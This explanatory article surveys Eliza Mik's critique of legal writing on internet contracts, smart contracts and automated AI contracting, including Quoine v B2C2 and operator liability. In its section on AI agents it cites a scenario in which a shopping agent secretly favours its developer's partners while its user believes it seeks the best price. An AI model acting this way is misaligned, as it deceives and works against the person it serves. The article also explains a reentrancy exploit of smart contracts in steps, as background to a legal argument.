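# Eliza Mik's critique of technological hype in legal scholarship

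## What does Eliza Mik say is wrong with legal writing about technology?

Eliza Mik is a contract lawyer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong who studies how contract law applies to new technology. She argues that much legal scholarship on the subject misdescribes what the technology does and then offers solutions to problems that do not exist. Her early work criticized writers on "Internet contracting". She has since made the same complaint about work on blockchains and smart contracts, on software that makes contracts without a person reviewing each one, and on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text.

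Mik came to the subject from practice. According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Prof. Eliza Mik*, she worked in-house for software and telecommunications companies in Australia, Poland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, advising on matters including software licensing, digital signatures and technology purchases. Her 2007 doctorate from the University of Sydney dealt with the private law of e-commerce and the automation of transactions. At Sydney she also wrote a chapter titled *The Technological Premises* (2007), and she has continued to approach legal questions through their technical premises. She taught at Singapore Management University from 2010 to 2018, spent 2019 at Melbourne Law School and moved to Hong Kong in January 2021.

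Mik's papers have followed legal scholars' enthusiasms from one technology to the next. In *The Unimportance of Being "Electronic" or Popular Misconceptions about "Internet Contracting"* (2011), she attacked the idea that online contracts are a special kind of contract. In *Smart contracts: terminology, technical limitations and real world complexity* (2017), she urged readers to separate predictions of revolution from commercial and technical reality. In *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (2022), she argued that existing principles easily accommodate automated contracting. *Contractual Deepfakes* (2026) denies that LLMs can draft contracts fit for a particular deal.

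### The legal and technical terms

In the common law, the legal system of England and the many countries that took their law from it, a contract is an agreement that the courts will enforce. Lawyers also use the word for the document that records the agreement, but Mik insists on distinguishing the two. Most contracts don't need to be in writing, and a document can exist without an agreement, as with a blank template or a draft abandoned when the deal fell through.

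Courts apply the objective theory of contract to decide whether two people agreed, and on what. They judge a party's words and conduct by what these reasonably convey to the other side, regardless of what the party privately thought, and a signature normally binds even a person who never read the document. Much of Mik's work starts from this rule. A handshake, a letter and a click can all convey agreement under it, so a new way of communicating does not by itself require a new law.

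A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, which agree on each new entry by a fixed procedure. Anyone may join a permissionless blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, and no organisation is in charge of it. Bitcoin's blockchain mainly records payments. Ethereum was designed to run programs as well, and these are called smart contracts. A smart contract may also be a contract in law, or it may be a lottery, a game or a wallet for digital currency. It has no access to events outside the blockchain, such as the arrival of a ship, so it depends on a source called an oracle for data about them.

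Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text until it predicts well how a passage will continue. It then produces new text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the user's request and what it has already written. Mik stresses the gap between training, when the model acquires its patterns of word use, and the later moment when someone asks it for a document about a particular transaction.

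### The method

Mik does not set out her method as a list, but four steps recur in her papers.

1. Establish from technical sources what the technology does. "Technology is a question of fact", writes Mik, in *Smart Contracts: Tales of Trust and Certainty* (2022), and the facts come before any choice of legal response.
2. Separate the technology's name from its function. A program does not become a contract because engineers named it one.
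3. Ask whether existing law already covers that function.
4. Only if it does not, ask whether to make new law.

The 2011 paper applies this reasoning to the small question of when an emailed acceptance creates a contract. An acceptance normally takes effect when it reaches the person who made the offer. Under an exception known as the postal rule, a posted acceptance takes effect when the sender posts it. Many writers reasoned that because online messages are instantaneous, emailed acceptances must follow the normal rule.

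Mik begins with the word "electronic". Engineers describe Internet communication in five layers, with the physical transmission of impulses at the bottom and applications such as email at the top. "Electronic" describes the bottom layer, but telephone calls involve electrical impulses too, so the word is no help in classifying contracts. The differences that matter arise at the top. A fast message can still fail to arrive because two email systems are incompatible or a cautious spam filter rejects a genuine acceptance. Two people at their desks can use email almost as a conversation, while a telephone call can end on an answering machine. Mik therefore replaces the question about speed with the question of whether the exchange worked like a face-to-face meeting, where each side notices at once if the other has not heard. If it did, the normal rule can apply; otherwise, the postal rule is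 at least worth considering. Mik thinks that no single answer is possible for all email.

In American terminology, a website uses a "click-wrap" agreement if it makes the user press an "I agree" button, and a "browse-wrap" agreement if it merely links to its terms. Many writers regarded browse-wrap agreements as unenforceable. Mik replies that in the decided cases the link was often hard to find, so the defect was a lack of notice, and the common law had rules about notice long before the web. A user who knows that a contract is on offer and that terms exist can agree to them by continuing to use the site.

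A legal rule can cover a situation and still deal with it badly. Mik concedes that applying the objective theory of contract strictly often produces undesirable results, such as holding people to promises they never meant to make. She also excludes consumer protection and regulation from the paper. Her finding that contract law needs no new categories therefore doesn't settle whether consumers need more protection than contract law gives them.

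This method does not always lead Mik to conclude that there is "nothing new". A website's owner cannot control how a page appears on the user's screen, and a browser setting may hide the notice meant to bring the terms to the user's attention. The objective theory assumes that both sides see the same statement. Mik asks who should bear the risk when they do not, and leaves the question open. In *Some technological implications for ascertaining the contents of contracts in web-based transactions*, Mik (2011) sets out to identify legal uncertainties of this sort. Some years later, the University of Queensland conceded in its announcement of Mik's lecture *The Resilience of Contract Law in Light of Technological Change* that the objective theory becomes difficult to rely on when contract terms appear in settings that people do not think of as commercial.

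### How errors enter the literature

In *Tales of Trust and Certainty*, Mik traces the mistakes to what lawyers read. A legal scholar who wants to know what a smart contract is will find promotional accounts, which make sweeping claims about a world without banks or lawyers, and engineering papers, which describe the technology in detail but use legal words such as "contract" loosely. Mik thinks legal writers make matters worse because they "recycle" common statements without confirming them, so a claim that has appeared in a few law journals starts to look like an established fact.

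Mik finds very different definitions of a smart contract in writing about the technology. She collects descriptions of it as low-level code on a blockchain, as the execution of a digital contract, as a conditional instrument for transferring money, and as legal terms embedded in hardware and software. Yet the writing she surveys consistently describes smart contracts as bringing certainty and removing the need for trust, which is oddly confident given the disagreement about what they are.

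Her neatest example is the verb "to execute". Executing a contract means signing its final version, while executing a smart contract means running its code on a blockchain. People commit themselves to something by signing, but computers can run any program, whether it embodies a bargain, operates a lottery or contains a mistake. A lawyer who reads that a smart contract "executes automatically" may think that an agreement has come into force or that somebody has kept a promise, when the phrase means only that the code runs. Engineers' other verbs are less misleading, since they usually speak of creating, deploying and calling smart contracts rather than forming or performing them.

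Mik gives examples of such errors but doesn't measure how common they are. She cites several law articles for the belief that code guarantees performance, but one of the most extravagant phrases she quotes, "absolute confidence in possible outcomes", comes from Gavin Wood, one of the engineers behind Ethereum. Her footnotes also cite legal writing that got the technology right, including a law review article by Shaanan Cohney and David Hoffman to which she refers readers for the details of how Ethereum runs code. Other scholars share her diagnosis. She quotes Andrés Guadamuz, who complained in 2019 that most analysis of smart contracts had taken their likeness to contracts at face value.

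Mik makes the same complaint about AI. A webinar notice from the Victorian Society for Computers and the Law describes legal scholarship as "overrun by sensationalistic descriptions" of AI, and *Contractual Deepfakes* attributes the hype about language models to a general reluctance to engage with how they work.

### How much technology a lawyer needs

Mik expects some readers to object to the technical detail in *Tales of Trust and Certainty*. She answers that some detail is indispensable, keeps to what illustrates the legal point, and leaves the rest to technical references. Too much of it can mislead as well: in 2011 she was just as impatient with lawyers who dwelt on the fact that email travels in packets. The useful details are those that could change the legal answer. A lawyer does not have to be able to write a smart contract. But one who reads that smart contracts guarantee performance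 should know enough to ask what happens when the code contains an error, and whether anything in the blockchain would catch it. (Mik's answer is that nothing would.)

Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, also wanted lawyers taught about blockchain, but to promote its use. Legal Futures' *Vos*, a news report from the launch of guidance on the technology, says he urged those concerned to "strain every sinew" to educate lawyers, so that English law can become the preferred law for blockchain transactions. In his view, people need to understand how blockchains and similar ledgers will change business by "recording immutably every aspect of every transaction", but they "do not need to understand the technical details".

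Vos's description is the kind of claim Mik wants details about, though he was not responding to her. A blockchain stores what someone has entered in it, and a smart contract that pays on delivery relies on an oracle to report that the goods arrived.

Knowing the details does not settle whether to favour a technology, either. Wood, the source of the phrase about absolute confidence, knows Ethereum about as well as anyone could. He and Andreas Antonopoulos warn in their textbook, which Mik quotes against the enthusiasts, that a smart contract does exactly what is written, "which is not always what the programmer intended". A technically literate lawyer can check both statements, but that will not decide whether English law should compete for blockchain business, which is a matter of commercial policy.

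### Two objections to the method

A critic could object that technical descriptions go out of date. In the 2011 paper, people tweet from their BlackBerries and website owners design for Internet Explorer because it has the most users, but little in the argument depends on these details. Whether the user could see the terms still matters when the contract is made in a phone app instead of a browser. *Contractual Deepfakes* is more vulnerable to the objection because its conclusion rests on claims about what LLMs cannot do. Mik anticipates this and argues that neither better training nor fuller instructions would remove the limits. Seven months later, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) reported in *Generative Gap Filling* that LLMs shown the rest of a real contract recovered a hidden negotiated term nearly nine times in ten, compared with about half the time for lay readers. They were testing an old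 assumption about how courts fill gaps in contracts, not replying to Mik, and predicting one missing term is easier than drafting a whole agreement. But a lawyer who follows Mik's method would have to return to the first step after reading their paper, and the method includes no guidance on how often to do so.

The other difficulty is that lawyers and legislators may have to prepare before anyone is sure of the facts. At the event that Legal Futures reported, Vos said that the opportunity for English law "will not last forever". Tom Grogan, who headed the technology consultancy of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, predicted that mainstream businesses would come in only once legislators had built "guardrails" to reassure them. Neither man mentioned Mik in the reported remarks, but both saw a disadvantage in waiting, which her four steps do not take into account. But legislators who act early have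 to rely on the descriptions then in circulation. Mik lists attempts to regulate smart contracts in Arizona, Nevada and California from 2017 and 2018, when the term had no settled meaning.

Vos also described a reform that fits Mik's method well. Claimants in disputes over smart contracts and digital assets were having difficulty with the rules on when they may serve court papers on a defendant abroad. Vos and his deputy, Sir Colin Birss, set up a sub-committee to consider widening the permitted grounds. They could amend the existing rule that caused the problem without creating a new legal category for blockchains.

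## Were legal scholars wrong about blockchains and smart contracts?

Mik attacks the claims that smart contracts remove the need for trust and guarantee performance, and that they will therefore displace banks, courts and lawyers. Some of the people she cites did make these claims, but the legal scholars among them were usually more careful than her summaries suggest.

### Who made the claims

In 2017 Mik mostly criticized "technical writings", meaning white papers and blogs that programmers treat as authoritative, though many would not survive peer review. She blames much of the confusion on a 1990s paper by Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who introduced the term "smart contract". Later writers cited the vending machine as an early example. It hands over a drink to anyone who pays, so it looks like a contract that performs itself. Mik replies that in law the machine only displays its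 owner's offer, and a contract arises when a customer puts in the money. The machine automates the sale, but it cannot embody the other terms, such as a warranty that the goods are fit for their purpose.

By 2022 Mik was naming more lawyers in her footnotes. She cites Sarah Green, and Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell's *Contracts Ex Machina* (2017), for the claim that code guarantees performance. Yet Werbach and Cornell concluded that smart contracts would not displace contract law, because the law's essential job is to provide a remedy after something has gone wrong. Green's article is about interpretation and rectification (correcting a document that misstates an agreement), which are both work for courts. Mik lists another article by Werbach as an example of the search for certainty in code, although its subtitle is *Why the Blockchain Needs the Law*. In the same footnote she cites Primavera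 De Filippi and two colleagues, whom she cites again later in the paper to support her own point that users of a smart contract have to trust whoever wrote it.

Aaron Wright and De Filippi came closer to the position Mik attacks. In 2015 they predicted a body of rules administered by self-executing code, which they called *lex cryptographia*. She takes the phrase "free from the reach of regulation" from them. But they also argued that governments would need new ways to regulate the technology, so they were not predicting the end of law. A critical review of their later book, *Blockchain and the Law*, calls its description of the technology clear and readable.

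Other legal writers did the kind of checking that Mik asks for. Bacon, Michels and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Demystified*, explained how the technology works before turning to its legal implications. Yeung (2019), in *Regulation by Blockchain*, asked whether blockchain systems could operate beyond the reach of conventional law. Neither work was a reply to Mik. Her charge therefore holds against only some lawyers, who accepted the technical claim that code guarantees performance but still reached fairly cautious conclusions.

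### What a blockchain can establish

Mik accepts that a blockchain reliably records who holds its own coins. Bitcoins exist only as entries in Bitcoin's record, so if the network's computers agree that an account holds five bitcoins, it does. Mik argues that this reliability does not extend to smart contracts, which are programs that people write and place on the blockchain. The computers run each program and agree on the result, but they do not check whether the program is well written or matches the parties' bargain.

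The word "validation" obscures the difference between technical and legal validity. The network validates a payment by checking technical conditions, such as whether the sender used the right private key, the secret code that controls an account. These checks do not establish that the payment was due, or that nobody used threats to obtain the agreement behind it. Mik compares them to a bank's records, which prove that money moved but not why.

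Mik and Kelvin Low, then a law professor at City University of Hong Kong, argued in *Pause the Blockchain Legal Revolution* (2019) that even Bitcoin depends on people. Their summary for an Oxford law blog cites a bug in Bitcoin's code that would have let malicious participants inflate the supply of a currency known for its fixed limit. People who trust Bitcoin are therefore also trusting the few programmers who maintain it.

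### A program that pays too early

The records on a blockchain can be accurate even when the program that produced them is defective. Suppose that a smart contract holds 100 coins deposited by several people, and that 10 of the coins came from an attacker. The program handles a withdrawal in three steps:

1. Look up the caller's balance.
2. Send the caller that number of coins.
3. Set the caller's balance to zero.

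On Ethereum, the recipient can be a program that runs when it receives a payment. The attacker writes one that responds to each payment by requesting another withdrawal. The first request checks the balance, which is 10, and sends 10 coins, leaving 90. The second request begins before the first reaches step 3, so the balance is still 10 and another 10 coins are sent, leaving 80. After ten requests the attacker has all 100 coins, 90 of which belonged to other people. The unfinished requests reach step 3 and set the attacker's balance to zero only after the coins are gone. Swapping the last two steps would have prevented the theft, because the balance would already have been zero when the second request began.

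Programmers call this a reentrancy bug. Every computer on the network would run the program, get the same result and correctly record that the attacker now holds 100 coins.

In 2016 an attacker exploited such a bug in the DAO, a set of smart contracts through which investors pooled ether, Ethereum's currency, to fund projects. Low and Mik put the loss at about US$50 million of the US$168 million raised, but in 2022 Mik put it at over US$60 million. The attacker took ether, whose price fell as the news spread, so the dollar figure depends on when one values it.

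The investors got their money back. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the technical record of the rescue, describes it as an "irregular state change" that moved ether from a list of accounts into a new contract without changing the rules for running programs. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork* dates the change to 20 July 2016. The rescue complicates Mik's claim that a blockchain makes errors permanent, since an error can be overridden if enough people agree. But it does not support the view that code replaces trust, because the investors depended on the goodwill of people with whom they had no contract. Some participants refused the change and kept the old record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

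### What was coded and what was agreed

A program without bugs can still do the wrong thing. Mik imagines a smart contract whose description promises a monthly payment from account A to account B for a year. The code also sends 0.1% of each payment to an anonymous account C. On a payment of $1,000 that is one dollar, which the holders of accounts A and B could easily miss. Anyone can inspect the code, but most users cannot read it, so they rely on the description and are still trusting the programmer. Experts can test the program, but not against every other program that might later interact with it.

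Programmers normally correct their errors after release, but they can't do this with a smart contract that nobody can alter. If somebody can alter it, its users have to trust that person. This is a dilemma for anyone who claims that smart contracts eliminate trust. It matters less to users who only want to reduce trust, since they might accept a program that its developers can repair after a publicly announced delay.

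A smart contract might also keep running when circumstances change, for example by admitting people to a building that new public health rules have closed. Mik adds that automatic performance takes away choices that contract law leaves open. A supplier may break a contract and pay damages because another buyer has offered more, and a customer may overlook a late delivery to preserve a good relationship. This argument seems weaker than her technical one. Losing these choices is a drawback, but some people dealing with strangers may accept it because a promise they can't back out of is worth more.

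Mik is more persuasive when she disputes the prediction that lawyers will have less to do. If a program goes wrong and neither party can interfere with it, it is hard to say that either broke the contract. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand who bears the loss, and may need a court if they do not.

### Oracles and "reasonable care"

An oracle that reports deliveries may be mistaken, hacked or bribed, and the blockchain offers no protection because the false report comes from outside it. The parties can require several oracles to agree, but Mik points out that their agreement establishes only what most of them reported.

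Some oracle networks make each participant deposit currency, which it forfeits for a false report. Mik thinks this works only while the deposits are worth more than the assets at stake. If the oracles stand to lose $1 million and a false report would release $5 million, someone could bribe them with more than they would lose and still profit. Oracle networks also suit some facts better than others. Many independent sources publish a share price, but perhaps only one company knows whether a container has reached its warehouse.

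Someone may also have to judge what is inside the container. Mik wrote in 2017 that only a trained specialist could authenticate a Louis Vuitton bag, by examining the stitching. Software may take over that job, but the parties would then have to trust the software and whoever supplied it.

Some contract terms cannot be written as code. A programmer can encode "deliver this box to this address by Friday", but "take reasonable care" does not correspond to a fixed list of actions, because what is reasonable depends on the situation. Programmers tend to regard such vagueness as bad drafting, but Mik argues that parties often want it because it lets them adapt without renegotiating. Trying to replace it with exact instructions for every situation would produce a much longer program, and longer programs contain more errors.

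This limits smart contracts but doesn't make them useless. The parties can put the payment terms in code and leave the rest in ordinary language. In 2022, Mik similarly recommended that programmers concentrate on provisions such as payment and delivery instead of translating the whole document into code.

### Blockchains as registers of property

Low and Mik apply the same reasoning to proposals to keep registers of land and other assets on permissionless blockchains. A land register describes something outside itself, so it can be wrong in ways that a record of bitcoins cannot. If a fraudster obtains the owner's private key and transfers the house, the transfer meets every technical condition. Low and Mik expect more of this kind of crime under a blockchain system, because most fraud already targets the user rather than the registry.

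A court that discovers fraud in an ordinary land register can order the registrar to correct the entry. A permissionless blockchain has no registrar. The court can still order the fraudster to transfer the asset back, but that is little use if nobody knows who or where the fraudster is.

Existing registers do not guarantee accuracy either, and the law decides how much weight an entry carries. A footnote in *Pause the Blockchain Legal Revolution* compares Singapore and Malaysia, which were one country from 1963 to 1965 and both use the Torrens system, in which registration itself confers title to land. Land fraud is very uncommon in Singapore and much more common in Malaysia. If the same type of register can produce such different results, much must depend on the institutions around it, which a blockchain would not supply.

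The most vivid objection is that blockchains can fork, or split into inconsistent versions. An accidental fork in Bitcoin in March 2013 lasted six hours. Other forks are permanent, and by 2019 there were at least five versions of Bitcoin. Holders of a currency can tolerate this because they end up with coins on both sides of the split. But a fork in a land register, as Low and Mik put it, "will not create a duplicate Blackacre Classic". (Blackacre is the imaginary estate used in law school examples, and "Classic" alludes to the cryptocurrency Ethereum Classic.) Two people could each point to a version of the register that names them as the owner of the same house.

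These objections do not apply to a permissioned blockchain, where an organisation controls access and can correct mistakes. Low and Mik themselves say that arguments about one type of blockchain do not apply to the other. But users of a permissioned register have to trust its operator, as they would with an ordinary database.

### Does it matter whether a smart contract is a contract?

Mik accepts that a smart contract can be a contract in law. The common law requires an intention to be bound and an exchange, but rarely a particular form, so Mik sees no legal obstacle to writing a contract in Ethereum's programming language. A weather app running on a blockchain, however, is not a contract, because nobody is exchanging anything.

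Mik has become steadily less interested in whether smart contracts are contracts in the legal sense. In 2022 she thought the debate "may be redundant", since nobody would analyse a wallet or a lottery program as a contract. In *Reverse Engineering Smart Contracts* (2025), she asks what anyone gains if smart contracts are legally contracts.

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, had already given a practical answer in its 2021 advice on smart legal contracts. It agreed with Mik that existing law could be applied to these contracts and recommended no new legislation, but it thought the analysis worth doing. For example, it proposed that a court interpreting a contract written only in code should ask what the code would mean to a reasonable person who understood it. Someone who has lost money through a badly coded loan needs to know how a court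 would interpret the code. In 2017, Mik had asked a closely related question, whether the code or the original agreement should prevail if they differ, and left it to future research.

Werbach and Cornell, who were not responding to Mik, also found smart contracts useful for legal theory. A smart contract is meant to prevent breach, whereas contract law mostly deals with its consequences, and this comparison helped them explain what contract law is for.

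In a 2023 article in the *Modern Law Review*, Michael Anderson Schillig, a law professor at King's College London, argued that legal writing about blockchain, by sceptics as well as enthusiasts, follows its own hype cycle, in which excitement gives way to disillusionment and then to a more settled view. His argument is a reason for caution about Low and Mik's verdict, only three years after the DAO, that the blockchain legal revolution was a damp squib. It does not affect Mik's technical points, since flaws such as reentrancy bugs exist whatever stage the debate has reached.

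### How people use the technology now

Much of the recent growth has been in stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money. The GENIUS Act, which the United States passed in July 2025, requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to hold reserves against them. Holders rely on a company and its regulators, much as bank customers do. Institutions also still run registers. In 2025 the Dubai Land Department began a pilot that lets investors buy shares of a property as tokens on a public blockchain, but the department remains the authority on ownership. The Australian stock exchange planned to settle share trades on a distributed ledger, a plan Low and Mik cited in 2019, but it abandoned the project in 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million.

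All this supports Mik, but smart contracts are still important, as she acknowledged in 2022. She noted that they run the lending and trading services known as decentralized finance, and wrote that their role, described this way, is "impossible to trivialize". These services mostly handle assets that exist on the blockchain, where her objections about oracles and registers are weakest. Her objection about bugs still applies. In November 2025 an attacker took more than US$100 million from one such service, Balancer, by exploiting a rounding error in code that several firms had audited.

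*We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law*, on the Columbia Law School Blue Sky Blog, reports that litigants now plead "code is law" as a defence. They argue that whatever a program permits is lawful, which would make the DAO attack lawful.

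## Does "autonomous" software create new problems for contract law?

Most smart contracts follow steps that a programmer fixed in advance. Other programs calculate a price, choose a supplier or settle terms without anyone reviewing the result, and some legal scholars think that contracts made this way need new law. Mik disagrees, and courts and legislatures mostly share her view that such a contract binds the operator, the person or firm on whose behalf the program runs. They have found it harder to decide what should happen when the program produces a contract that no sensible operator would have accepted.

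### The argument Mik rejects

The argument depends on a distinction between software that carries a person's message and software that decides what the message will be. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) calls these "passive" and "active". With active software, the human operator only sets rules or objectives, and the program decides the terms and concludes the contract. From there the argument runs:

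1. The program acts autonomously.
2. Its operator therefore does not intend the particular contract, and may not even know about it.
3. A contract needs an intention on each side.
4. Either there is no contract, or the intention belongs to the program.

Scholars who prefer the second option in step 4 may treat the program as an agent, which in law means someone with authority to make contracts for another person. Some go further and want to give it legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties.

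Mik (2025), in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*, complains that the "no intention" theory returns every couple of years, along with headlines that artificial general intelligence is imminent. She thinks both options rest on muddled technical terms, a disregard for long-standing commercial practice and a misunderstanding of the role of mental states in making a contract.

### Mik's answer

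Mik mainly disputes step 3, because under the objective theory a party's private thoughts do not normally count. In *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, Mik adds that the common law generally disregards how a statement came about. Suppose a supplier's website quotes $40 for a part and a customer orders one. It makes no difference whether an employee typed the price last week or a program calculated it a second ago, and nobody at the supplier needs to have thought about that customer. If the supplier could disown the quote as the product of "mindless computer operations", customers could not safely rely on a price on a screen.

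Step 1 uses "autonomous" in a technical sense: the program runs without a person directing each action. A program can be autonomous in this sense without acting on its own account in law. Mik (2020), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, called the supposed difficulties "non-existent problems". According to a podcast episode about the paper, Tech & Law Digest's *When AI Signs the Contract* (2026), she distinguishes a system's operator from the user who deals with it, and attributes what the system does to the operator. She rejects theories that separate the system from its operator, treat it as an agent or credit it with human qualities.

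In Mik's view, operators still have some protection because they can rely on existing rules about apparent mistakes. In 2003 a Singapore retailer's website offered printers worth $3,854 for $66. Buyers who ordered hundreds of them could not enforce the sale because they knew the price was an error. The same rule can apply when a program makes the error.

Legislation supports the same view. As Hoffman notes in *Agentic...Zombies?*, 49 American states have adopted a statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure,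 the Model Law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Mik belongs to UNCITRAL's expert group on the digital economy, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

Mik has also considered whether automation could go so far that it no longer makes sense to speak of human participation. In a seminar announcement from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, she replies that computers' speed, and the number of factors they can process, are no reason to abandon established principles. That answers the case of a program that does what a human trader does, only faster, but it is less complete for a program whose choices its operator cannot explain. In 2025, Mik's position was that, in principle, only the output of a computation matters, not how the computation works. A case from Singapore tests that claim.

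### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also placed most of the standing orders that kept trading going there. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but neglected to update the program that generated those orders. The program lost access to outside market prices. The judgment in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) traces what followed on 19 April:

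- Few orders remained in the market where users exchanged bitcoin for ether.
- Two traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software calculated from the abnormal prices that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
- The best offer came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program needed a price to work from even in an empty market, so its director, Maxime Boonen, had written in a fallback of 10 bitcoins per ether.

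The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins per ether. In 13 trades, the two traders bought roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins, which would normally have cost about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, because its terms described a completed order as irreversible. They also held that the trades were binding contracts, formed when one program accepted the other's offer, although neither side knew at the time that it was making them. The judges compared the programs to an automatic ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer by setting it up to take money, and the decision supports Mik on this point.

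Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, the rule under which the printer buyers lost. In Singapore a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Applying these rules to two programs that trade with each other raises the question of whose knowledge counts.

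Low and Mik had raised this difficulty after the trial, in another post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019). A firm that does not know it is making a contract cannot know that the other side has made a mistake. Taken strictly, this reasoning would protect everyone who trades by algorithm from the doctrine, a result they said "cannot be correct". They also thought it unrealistic to credit a programmer with knowledge of a mistake that had not yet happened. So in 2019 Mik saw at least one real problem in applying contract law to automated trading.

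The Singapore Court of Appeal quoted this passage and answered it, a rare direct reply to Mik's work. The majority said that the programmer's knowledge matters, but that the programmer need not have foreseen the exact mistake. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. They would also count anything he learned before the contract was formed, so a firm cannot discover a fault and leave its program running to profit from it. Boonen had chosen the fallback price to keep the program working, and the majority found neither the necessary knowledge nor unconscionable conduct. They also thought the traders had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work normally, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

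The fifth judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades, because any reasonable trader who learned of the prices and the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error at once. Quoine had made a similar argument, asking the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the sale. The majority rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen a method of trading that gave nobody a final chance to check the terms.

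The majority's approach gives traders certainty, which Mik also values. But it awkwardly puts a programmer who never considered why anyone would pay 250 times the market price in a better position than one who did. Although the programs' output was enough to show that contracts existed, the judges had to examine how B2C2's program worked, and why Boonen wrote it that way, to decide whether the contracts should stand.

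### Programs that nobody can explain

The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. They could trace the price of 10 bitcoins back to the person who had typed it in. If a program had instead learned its pricing strategy from millions of past trades, and its responses varied, there might be no line of code to ask a programmer about. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose mental state would then matter, a question that the reasoning in *Quoine* does not answer.

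Lauren Scholz, an American contract scholar, accepts in *Algorithmic Contracts* that standard doctrine can handle many contracts made by algorithm. She focuses on the difficult ones, which involve "black box" programs whose decision procedures people cannot understand in advance and often cannot reconstruct afterwards. In *Toward a Consumer Contract Law for an Algorithmic Age*, she argues that these contracts are also enforceable between businesses, because the program is a "constructive agent" whose acts indicate the company's intent. Companies that are responsible for their algorithms will take more care over them, and can agree in advance who bears which losses.

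Scholz and Mik reach the same result for different reasons, though Scholz was not replying to Mik. The difference would matter if an operator argued that its program had exceeded its authority, because that defence makes sense only if the program is an agent rather than a tool.

James Toomey, who teaches contract law at the University of Iowa, attacks the objective theory itself. In Hoffman's summary, Toomey imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. To an observer this looks like agreement, so under a strict objective theory there should be a contract. Toomey thinks it absurd for a court to enforce an exchange in which no person meant anything. He concludes that outward signs matter because they are good evidence of what people actually agreed to.

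This seriously challenges Mik's explanation of contract law, though Hoffman does not present it as a reply to her. It challenges her practical conclusion less, since Toomey would still enforce an agreement between two people to accept whatever a model produced, and people run commercial systems. Hoffman objects that many disputes will fall between these cases, because the operator authorised the program but never agreed to the particular transaction.

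### Who bears the loss?

If every output of a program binds its operator, then the operator is bound even when the program malfunctions. In *Contracts Formed by Software*, Ooi (2018) considered this too harsh and proposed binding the operator unless the other party knew of the mistake. Mik finds a similar protection in existing law.

Existing contract law may not be enough. David Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, of the American Arbitration Association, have described several disputes they expect soon. In one, a company's purchasing software agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. A configuration error makes it accept a clause requiring the company to cover certain losses of the suppliers. On Monday the staff notice nothing, accept the goods and pay the invoices. Under the doctrine of ratification, someone who knowingly takes the benefit of an unauthorised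 act adopts it, including terms they never read. The company will say that it did not know, and the suppliers will say that it deliberately avoided finding out.

Under a simple application of attribution, the company is bound. The exception for known mistakes would rarely help the company, since suppliers often ask for such clauses and would have no reason to suspect an error. The UNCITRAL Model Law would rarely help either, because it stops a party from relying on an action that the operator could not reasonably have expected only if that party knew or should have known this.

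Perhaps the company should pay, because it chose the program and the suppliers relied on the deal when they shipped the goods. Hoffman warns that if "my agent did it" were a defence, companies would deploy their agents more aggressively. Making the company pay looks less fair if the error came from a developer's update that the company could not inspect, and the developer had disclaimed all liability.

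The paper also discusses disputes that attribution was never meant to settle. When two programs negotiate, the parties may later disagree about whether the final agreement is in the published terms, the programs' logs or the platform's settings. When a purchase fails, the model's developer, the company that built the agent, the platform and the payment processor may all blame one another.

A principal is the person for whom an agent acts. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that developers are hidden principals because they continue to influence an AI agent after a customer has deployed it. For example, a shopping agent might favour its developer's commercial partners while its user believes it is looking for the best price. *Quoine* involved a simpler version of this problem, since the exchange owned the program that bought ether for the two traders.

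In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) identifies related problems of loyalty, discretion and unequal information. The usual remedies are to give agents incentives, monitor them and punish misconduct. Kolt doubts these will work on systems that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. Neither he nor Lee claims contracts made by AI agents are invalid. They are mostly concerned with the relationship between the user, the system and its developer, whereas Mik's rule governs the relationship between the operator and the other party to the contract. One can accept her rule and still think operators need better remedies against developers.

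Zhai's *Autonomous systems* (2026) is closer to Mik's position. Zhai examines the legal status of autonomous systems, the validity of their contracts and their unexpected outputs, and concludes that none of these requires a special legal regime. There is good evidence for this conclusion on validity. On unexpected outputs, *Quoine* shows that existing doctrine can produce an answer, but five experienced judges could not agree on what it was.

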